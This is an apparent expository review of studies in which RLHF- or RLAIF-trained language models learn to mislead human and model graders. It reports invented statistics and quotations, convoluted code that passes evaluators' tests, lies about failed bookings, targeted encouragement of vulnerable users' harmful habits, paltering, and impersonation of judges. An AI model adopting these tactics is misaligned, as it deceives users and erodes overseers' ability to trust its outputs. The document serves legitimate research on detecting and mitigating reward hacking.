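In the reading task, the policy received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer, and the other option was the wrong answer with the most votes. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python solution to an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, of which there were 34 on average.

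The policies were small models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The researchers trained them against three different rewards:

- For reading, a **task-specific reward model** learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments, which the researchers took from Khan and colleagues' debate study.
- Also for reading, a **general reward model** learned from 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena.
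- For programming, the reward was the crude score described earlier, a pass on the benchmark's two simplest tests.

People then judged the policies from before and after training. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave each ten practice arguments. They dropped those who did badly, especially those who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. For the programming task, they hired 20 students with Python experience, removed those who cheated or tested carelessly, and kept ten.

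The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer in the reading task, where a correct verdict paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. They had ten minutes for each program in the programming task, where a verdict given with full confidence paid $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. They didn't know which version of the policy they were judging, and nobody judged the same question twice. Their selection, pay and incentives were probably better than those of many of the annotators who supply training data.

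### Approval rose without accuracy

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Human error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
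| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rates were calculated only on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise. People accepted far more wrong answers because the policy had changed how it presented them.

The error rates for reading are worse than they look, because a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. If half the answers are right, which is roughly true of this task, then *J*, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is

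J = 1 − 2 × (error rate)

With the general reward, J fell from about 0.18 to 0.04, so the verdicts carried almost no information about which answers were right. With the task-specific reward, it fell from about 0.14 to −0.17. In Rad and colleagues' model of training, a negative J means that wrong answers spread. The −0.17 depends on an error rate of 58.5%, which is uncertain by at least six points either way because there were only 250 questions. But even an error rate of 52% would make human approval useless as a training signal here.

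Evaluators of the reading task also accepted more wrong answers with full confidence after training. In programming, evaluators accepted most of the extra wrong answers with 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew the problems were hard. The payment scheme discouraged people from answering "unsure", so the confidence levels are not true probabilities.

### What the policies learned

The reading policy invented evidence both before and after training. At first the inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and people noticed, but after training they looked like real evidence. In one argument about open-access publishing, the trained policy supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics on the economic benefits to Britain and the United States. The evaluator agreed, writing that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained policy also quoted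 real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which misled even people who checked the quotation.

The trained policy's arguments were also more consistent. The original policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, so readers could tell that something was wrong. Training removed many of these contradictions and replaced obvious errors of cause and effect with subtler ones. Consistency is normally a good sign in an argument, so evaluators who had only three minutes had reason to rely on it.

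On programming tasks, the policy learned to write incorrect programs that passed the tests people were likely to try. Evaluators typically wrote three to five tests. Incorrect programs from the original policy usually failed the first test, while those from the trained policy could pass them all. The trained policy's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests, which were a weaker check than reading it.

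One pair of programs shows both effects. The original policy's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its structure was clear enough that the evaluator could find the mistake by reading one short function. The trained policy's program, a mass of nested loops and conditions, passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote.

The trained policy also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. This was an improvement, but evaluators had used those mistakes as a sign that a program was unsound, so the remaining faults became harder to notice. An assertive tone similarly hid factual errors from Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers.

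### Checks on the result

The researchers found no sign that evaluators did worse because they put in less effort. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading policy. They spent slightly longer checking the trained policy's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible people did not drive the averages. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The programming figure is nine out of ten people, and it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

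In the most informative check, the researchers trained the same policies on actual correctness instead of the flawed rewards and had people judge the answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. So reinforcement learning alone does not make a policy this misleading.

That check also showed a second weakness in human approval. Although the policies had become more accurate, approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. The reading policy had learned to pick the right answer but not to explain it well, and many evaluators said they were unsure. A developer choosing between the policies by human approval could have picked the less accurate one.

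Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that runs on a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but their probe did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment. Methods that catch deliberately planted deception may therefore miss habits that a model learns from an imperfect reward.

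### Could the policy have learned the right answers?

Wen and colleagues say they studied "a standard RLHF pipeline". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining the code and rerunning part of the experiment.

Neither reward model received the passage during training. Each scored only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

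The policy was also missing information. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question. 88.6% of the training examples failed this check, so in most cases the policy could only guess.

In the rerun, each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This left only the argument to improve. Such a policy is right about half the time whatever else it learns, so the flat accuracy in this task is weak evidence about whether human approval leads policies away from the truth.

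Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the general reward model the full passages. To fit the passages in, they switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the policy reason before answering and revised the reward model's prompt. During training, the reward rose and accuracy increased from 49% to 72%.

To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original setup. The new model or prompts must explain this difference, but the researchers did not have the computing time to test them separately.

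Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique that flawed rewards were part of the design. They argue that people with little time cannot check a long article either, so a reward model without the passage imitates realistic supervision. They add that many companies shorten inputs to save computing power, and that they never rewarded the policy for deceiving people or prompted it to do so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these restrictions. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study also lacked the passage, but unlike this reward model, they had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

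The reading task shows what happens when a policy cannot find the truth and its grader cannot check it, which is where theory predicts the widest gap between approval and accuracy. The critique is right that the task does not show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading when they could earn the same reward by being right. Developers can often avoid the situation in the task by supplying the missing text, but they can't do so for questions at the edge of human knowledge, or for a value such as care, where the grader has only the transcript.

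The critique does not invalidate the human results. The evaluators could read the whole passage, yet the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 23 to 24 percentage points after the model was trained. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing their improved policy's remaining errors were. They also define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy. That definition excludes a policy whose wrong answers become more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which is what Wen and colleagues were looking for.

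Still, higher accuracy limits how many wrong answers people can accept. The improved policy gets 28 of every 100 answers wrong, so people could accept at most 28 wrong answers per 100. In the original experiment with the general reward, about half the answers were wrong and people accepted about 70% of those, or about 35 per 100.

These objections apply less to the programming result. The experiment's code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped the policy's programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they did not rerun the task.

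### From an automatic reward to real people

No person judged the policies' outputs during any of this training. The policies learned from reward models or from two automatic tests, and people saw only the results. The finding is stronger in one way because, unlike the boat that went in circles, which would have fooled nobody, these policies also misled people whose verdicts they had never received, even though those people had the passage or could run the program.

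The evaluators' false positive rate rose by 18 to 24 points, far more than independent errors would produce, so they must have shared some weaknesses. One was a lack of time, since most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage. They might have caught many of the errors with more time, but the researchers did not vary the time limit.

In another way, the indirect training weakens the finding as evidence about human raters. In the reading task, the rewards were computed without the passage, so the policy was exploiting a grader that had less information than any of the evaluators. Raters with the passage would have penalised some of the invented quotations. In the programming task, the researchers built the reward by watching how their own evaluators tested code, so it is less surprising that programs that passed the reward's tests also passed the evaluators' tests.

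The experiment therefore can't show how much a policy would fool people if it trained on their own verdicts. It might fool them less, because people can check things that the reward could not, or more, because it could learn their weaknesses directly instead of finding by chance the ones they share with a reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the same question theoretically and sets out conditions under which preference data biases the reward towards agreement and then shifts the model's behaviour.

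### Policies that single out vulnerable users

Developers can also train on feedback from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up or down. This feedback costs nothing to collect and, unlike an annotator's rating, often comes from someone the policy has information about.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a policy does with that knowledge. They took a safety-trained Llama 3 8B and placed it in four kinds of conversation. Users talked about a personal problem such as gambling, asked for advice on trying something harmful, discussed politics, or wanted to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. In each round of training, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

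Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The policy told users that failed bookings had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error message and were happier not to hear about it. It agreed with extreme political views. It left out the drawbacks of harmful choices when users who made those choices would rate it higher afterwards. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The policy called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding detection, in the warm, encouraging tone of a therapist.

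In that first test, every user rewarded such replies. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users, the vulnerable ones, reward them. Each user had a short profile, which described vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice.

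A simple calculation shows why the profile matters. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit gains reward *g* from a vulnerable user and loses *l* with anyone else, and that a share *q* of users are vulnerable. A policy that can't tell them apart gains from encouragement only if

q · g > (1 − q) · l

When q is 2%, a policy that cannot recognise vulnerable users gains only if g is more than 49 times l. A policy that can recognise them gains whenever g is above zero, however few of them there are. A varied crowd of raters therefore no longer protects against individual quirks when the policy can tell who is rating it.

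The clue can be arbitrary. In one variation, half the users were vulnerable, and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The policy learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles called them gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another variation, both groups began with identical messages, so the policy had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

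#### Why ordinary checks missed it

Standard tests did not reveal the problem because most users got good advice. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained policy scored about the same as the original model on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety data into the training improved some benchmark scores, which made the policy look safer, but it had little effect on the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data.

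The researchers also used a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the good examples. This reduced harm in several settings. In the booking task, the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The question sounds considerate, and the judge often let it through. A filter that catches open lies may therefore push a policy towards pretending to have good values.

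The policies' written reasoning gave a similar impression. When the researchers asked a trained policy to reason before replying, it nearly always justified encouraging a harmful habit by appealing to the user's wellbeing. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, but a grader who read it would find plenty of concern for the user.

#### Simulated users

The "users" were also language models. Llama 3 8B played most of them, and GPT-4o-mini played those asking for advice about harmful choices. The researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would do so. The policy was exploiting model judges that stood in for human raters.

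It does show what training does once such raters exist, and the same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues argue that repeatedly deploying such policies to real users would be costly and might be unethical. However, companies do train on users' feedback. In the best-known case of this going wrong, OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

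Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit in this way. The policy usually has no information about the annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses common across the pool. The exception is an annotator who writes the prompts and chats with the model before rating it, since the conversation contains clues about the annotator. This is also a reason to treat users and annotators separately when asking how easily people are fooled.

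### Feedback after the consequences are known

A rater who judges advice as soon as it arrives has to predict how well it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the verdict later, once the rater has seen the result. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback are

immediate value = Σ b(s | reply) · U(s)

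hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(s)

where s is a possible state of the world and U(s) is how good things turn out for the user in that state. In the first line, b is what the user believes after reading the reply, so a policy can raise its reward by making the user too optimistic. In the second, P comes from a source that the reply can't influence, and false optimism gains nothing.

Waiting for real consequences is slow and can expose people to harm, so the researchers simulated the consequences. Their main test was set in an online shop. A customer needed a particular feature, such as an 8K television, and could learn about three products only by asking a chatbot. The customer's true benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For buying a product with the feature, it was the shop's lowest price for that feature divided by the price the customer paid.

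With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true benefit fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to say that products had features they lacked. When the rater learned whether the purchase met the customer's needs before giving feedback, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

Here too, the training feedback came from a model. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, predicted the outcome and gave the verdict. But the researchers then tested the finished chatbots on 200 real people in ten shopping scenarios:

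| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once buyers knew what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Right after the chat, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. Their ratings of the misleading one had no significant correlation with how much it had helped them. The chatbot had learned its false claims by interacting with a simulated customer, but the claims also worked on real customers, much as the arguments in Wen and colleagues' study did.

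These people weren't necessarily gullible. They couldn't see the products' features, and no rater, human or model, could have spotted a false claim from the conversation alone. The result is better evidence about when to ask for a rating than about whether to ask a human or a model.

In the human study, people who bought nothing did not learn any more about the products. If training used the same rule, the method would not correct a chatbot that wrongly talked customers out of a good purchase, like the booking assistant that discouraged travel.

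When raters judge values, hindsight would help most where bad conduct soon has a visible result. A rater who knew that the user with toothache had ended up in hospital would not prefer the sympathetic reply that never added up the dose. Flattery or bad moral advice may take years to do harm, and people may never trace the harm back to its cause. In such cases, a simulated outcome depends on the simulating model's predictions, including any mistakes about what good advice is.

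### Indifference to the truth

A chatbot might make more false claims after training because it is more confused about the facts or because it reports them less faithfully. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Machine Bullshit*, using the same shopping task and models trained on the same kind of simulated feedback. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for its truth.

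The researchers controlled what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it told the customer that the product had the desired feature:

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information was missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

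Before training, the chatbot was 76 percentage points more likely to claim a feature that was present than one that was absent. Afterwards the difference was 30 points, so customers could learn much less from its claims. False claims became most common when the information was missing and an honest chatbot would have said that it didn't know.

To find out what the model "believed", the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated a *bullshit index*:

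index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between this probability and what the chatbot told the customer. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow the internal estimate. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because its claims would depend on the estimate in reverse. An index near 1 means that the estimate hardly affects the claims. Training raised the index by 0.285. The internal estimates changed much less than the claims, so the chatbot had mostly kept the information and stopped passing it on.

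It also used more *paltering*, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The researchers estimated that before training, paltering reduced the customer's true benefit by 0.49 points and unsupported claims reduced it by 0.58. After training, the estimate for paltering rose to 0.89 points, while the estimate for unsupported claims hardly changed. A rater who checked every sentence for factual errors would pass a reply that used paltering, and might even consider it honest.

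People may find this kind of misleading language hard to recognise even when they look for it. In two studies, researchers compared labels from a model judge, o3-mini, with those of 1,500 people. The people barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched the majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of people agreed. When people were divided, there was no clear human verdict to match.

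## Training against model judges of correctness

To see how far a policy can exploit a model judge, researchers need questions with known answers and a judge that never sees the answers. Two experiments from 2026 used mathematics problems this way. One trained small models on their own verdicts, and the other trained a larger model against a weaker judge, with and without an AI critic.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

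Zhou used Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and a standard set of school word problems. In each round of training, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without an answer key. Zhou instructed it to grade strictly and to solve the problem independently. If it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, Zhou trained it to prefer the accepted one.

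After two rounds, Zhou tested the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,319 new questions. The judge passed 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The gap reached 74 points, close to the maximum possible of about 79.

Because the same model wrote and graded the answers, it might have become a more lenient grader. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained model grade answers from before and after a round of training. On a sample of 128 questions, its false positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. The 8-billion-parameter model was the strictest judge at the start, accepting 44% of wrong answers, but accepted 93% after training.

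After training, the wrong answers that the judge approved were shorter on average than those it had approved before, so padding does not explain why it approved them. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. In another run, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the key and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed, which suggests that training on the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

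Chance also affects whether a policy finds such a weakness. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five runs.

### Errors that fool other judges

If the policy had learned only its own judge's quirks, other judges should have caught the errors. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to four judges that were not used in training. The table shows one run. *J* is again the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

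| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | *J*, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (its own judge) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after the training, including judges from other developers and one that was more than three times the policy's size. The Llama judge's *J* fell almost as far as the others', even though it seems to have been the hardest to fool. It also accepted fewer right answers, about 65% compared with 75% before.

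A strict panel accepted an answer only if the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the Llama judge and the Gemma judge all accepted it. The panel passed 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. The average after training, over three runs, was 65%. Training had created much of this shared weakness. In the run shown in the table, the panel accepted 255 answers after training where it had rejected the policy's earlier answer, and in 117 of those cases none of the three judges had accepted the earlier answer.

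### Why adding judges does not help

Suppose three judges rely on how plausible an answer looks instead of working out the answer themselves. Each accepts 90% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of implausible ones. If half of the policy's wrong answers are plausible, each judge accepts 50% of all the wrong answers.

All three judges accept the same wrong answer about 36.5% of the time, because they tend to be wrong about the same answers. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would be 12.5% (0.5³). If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the strict panel, which needs all three judges to accept, accepts 73% of wrong answers (0.9³), and a majority vote accepts 97%.

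Zhou's proof covers any voting rule in which an extra vote for an answer can never cause the panel to reject it. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, so is the panel. Adding judges can lower the initial false positive rate, but it can't stop the rate from rising as the policy's errors become more plausible.

The measured panel behaved much like the imaginary one. It accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers, but would have accepted 47% if the judges' errors had been independent. The Llama judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two judges lowered the rate by less than two percentage points.

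Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges from 41% to 73%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers after this training, up from 56%. That rise was larger than the one after training on the policy's own verdicts. The policy apparently had to learn errors that fool judges in general to satisfy all three at once.

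Adding people to such a panel would help only if they rejected some of the answers that look plausible to models. They might do so if they did the calculation themselves rather than skimming the working for signs of competence.

### Making the judge answer first

The judges could solve these problems. Given only the question and time to work it out, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 93% of the time. It accepted wrong answers because it saw them before reaching its own, an effect Zhou calls anchoring.

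When told to recompute the answer and reject the policy's answer if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Both figures come from the 128-question sample, so 1.2% represents about one accepted wrong answer.

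A simple bound explains why this works. If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Therefore

false positive rate ≤ 1 − *s*

where *s* is the share of the problems in question that the judge solves correctly. With *s* at 0.93, the ceiling is 7%. The judge that had been told to recompute was ten times above this ceiling, so it can't have been reaching its answers independently, whatever its written working suggested.

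Having the judge solve the problem before it saw the policy's answer worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This removed the reward for convincing errors, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

The mechanical matching rule probably matters as much as the order. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy test, people also chose an answer before hearing the argument, but they could change it afterward, and many who had been right did.

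Having a judge answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In Zhou's programming test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs per problem and a judge picked the one it rated best. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, the gap between approval and correctness fell from 38 points to 23. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the judge, the gap grew from 59 points to 64, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

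The method works only for answers that can be matched exactly. In the paracetamol case, a judge could add up the dose before reading the reply and then compare totals, which would expose the sympathetic reply written without working out the total. The judge couldn't check sympathy or tact this way, because no single wording is right. Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could commit to a rubric in advance, but has not tested this.

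### How much depends on low accuracy

The 20% accuracy was partly due to the design. Zhou switched off the models' reasoning and asked for a short, fixed format so that the policy would make many mistakes on problems it could otherwise solve. This left a lot of room for approval to exceed accuracy.

The 4-billion-parameter model started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems when it could reason before answering, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only about nine points. On a test of factual questions, which it answered with 89% accuracy, approval stayed about four points below accuracy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, likewise saw policies exploit model judges only on hard problems, though their judges had reference answers and the researchers had taught the policies the tricks beforehand.

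A small gap between approval and accuracy does not mean the judge is reliable. With reasoning switched on, the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers after training. The gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers.

Accuracy can also be low when reasoning isn't suppressed. The model in the programming test could reason freely but solved only about 30% of the problems. When it judged its own programs, it accepted 45% of the wrong ones, even before any selection or training. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models things they can't yet do reliably, so some of their training will involve tasks where accuracy is similarly low.

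### A stronger policy against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a situation closer to what developers may face, where an older or smaller model judges a more capable one. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. They never updated the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

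In the baseline, the judge read the policy's solution and decided whether the final answer was right. The researchers averaged eight verdicts on each solution to get the reward, and used the answer key only for measurement.

The reward rose throughout training, but accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell. So the policy learned some mathematics from the judge before learning to exploit it, unlike Zhou's policy, whose accuracy hardly changed.

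The policy's tricks were cruder than Zhou's tidy arithmetic. It used authoritative language, declared some problems flawed, and added commentary written as if by the judge or an opponent in a debate. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

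A person who read these solutions would probably notice the false commentary. If so, the failure was more like the boat going in circles than like the arguments that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. But no human graded the solutions, and a person who discounted the commentary might still accept the mathematics.

Two other ways of using the judge also failed. When the researchers had it choose the better of two solutions, the policy exploited the judge faster than in the baseline. When they asked the policy to write its solution in short numbered steps, which seem easier to check, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

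The judge's errors also seemed to carry over to new problems. Training on the answer key led to much higher reward on training problems than on new ones, but the gap was smaller with the model judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick which fools the judge may work on almost any question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. This fits the idea that a policy can repeatedly exploit a fixed judge for reward.

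### Adding a critic

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. After writing a solution, it received a separate prompt to criticise that solution, and the judge read both before deciding. If the solution earned a reward of *r*, the critique earned 1 − *r*. The critic therefore gained by exposing convincing errors, which made them a risk for the policy.

The judge stayed reliable for much longer than in the baseline. Accuracy rose more slowly, reached a higher peak, and then held roughly steady:

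| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because several attempts at the same question are not independent. The averages cover three baseline runs, four debate runs with slightly different settings, and a single run with the answer key.

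The steadiness after the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training the baseline. The reward keeps rising even after accuracy starts to fall. A developer with a key could stop at the peak, but wouldn't need a judge.

Some of that steadiness may have come from slower training. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solutions. A policy that learns more slowly would take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But preliminary debates with a critic that did not learn alongside the policy did no better than the baseline.

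More rounds helped a weaker judge. When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, the baseline policy exploited it sooner. Adding a critic slowed this down, and letting the policy reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, the policy was almost as accurate as with the standard judge and one critique.

Debate may help only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that a critic is useful when it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone. The paper's data are consistent with this, but its critic and judge shared a base model, so the difference in skill was small.

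### The critic exploits the judge too

The critic could also earn reward by fooling the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post about the work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that accuracy collapsed in these runs. The researchers then limited the critic to 50–150 words and penalised it for writing more.

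The limit kept the training stable but did not make the critic honest. The critic's standard instructions were that its "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost" and that it should confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic instructed only to make the strongest case against the solution. Some of its critiques exposed real gaps, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem or used bold type and capital letters to insist that a flaw was catastrophic.

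With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem. These inventions often persuaded the judge, much as made-up evidence persuaded Wen and colleagues' evaluators. A judge with little capacity to check claims seems to be vulnerable for much the same reason as a person with little time.

The reward could override bad instructions as well as good ones. When the researchers told the policy to give wrong answers, it eventually ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching a similar peak accuracy.

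Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because developers discard it after training and keep only the policy that writes solutions. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who must make the strongest case regardless of guilt. The comparison works only if the judge can discount the critic's bad arguments. Otherwise the policy learns to avoid whatever the critic can attack, including correct but unusual reasoning. A tight word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

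Helping the judge decide correctly was harder than fooling it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although a model trained to give the verdict directly learned to do so fairly well. The researchers think the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change.

Mathematics suits debate because a critic can point to a specific false step. A critic of the sympathetic paracetamol reply could point to the missing sum, but a critic of a reply's tone would have nothing comparable to show the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to see through persuasive or flattering arguments where there is no specific error to point to.

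### The same measures for people and judges

The results can be set beside those from training on human approval:

| Measure | People, in Wen and colleagues' study | Judge in Zhou's study | Judge without a critic, in Kenton and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Rose by 6 to 14 points | Rose by 22 points | Rose throughout |
| Accuracy | Barely changed | Barely changed | Rose, then fell |
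| Wrong answers accepted | Rose by 18 to 24 points | Rose by about 25 points | Not reported |
| Ability to tell right from wrong | Fell to about zero or below in the reading task | *J* fell from 0.31 to 0.06 | Fell steadily |

Kenton and colleagues measure the last quantity with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when the judge's verdicts match the answer key perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. It is a rescaled version of *J*:

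MCC = *J* · √[*a*(1 − *a*) / *P*(1 − *P*)]

where *a* is accuracy and *P* is the pass rate. On this scale, the judge in Zhou's study fell from about 0.28 to 0.09. The two measures always have the same sign, so a fall towards zero means much the same in both experiments.

The general pattern is similar for people and model judges. Approval rises without a matching rise in accuracy, and verdicts become less informative about which answers are right. But the sizes of these changes do not show which grader is easier to fool.

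One problem with the comparison is that both model judges supplied the reward and then graded the results, whereas Wen and colleagues' human evaluators never supplied any reward. They were more like Zhou's four outside judges, whose false positive rates rose by 9 to 25 points. The human evaluators' rates rose by 18 to 24 points, which is within that range.

The starting points also differ. The Gemma judge already accepted 76% of wrong answers before training, so its rate could rise by only 24 points, and it rose by 15. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, people's rate started at 41% and rose by 24 points. People look easier to fool if we compare the rises in points, but the judge looks easier to fool if we compare each rise with the largest one possible, which gives about 65% for Gemma and about 41% for people. Neither measure is clearly the right one.

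The amount of training is also hard to match. Zhou's policy trained on 128 questions in each of two short rounds, while Kenton and colleagues trained a far more capable model much more heavily. Wen and colleagues used yet another algorithm and different rewards. A grader that seems robust after a short run might fail after a longer one.

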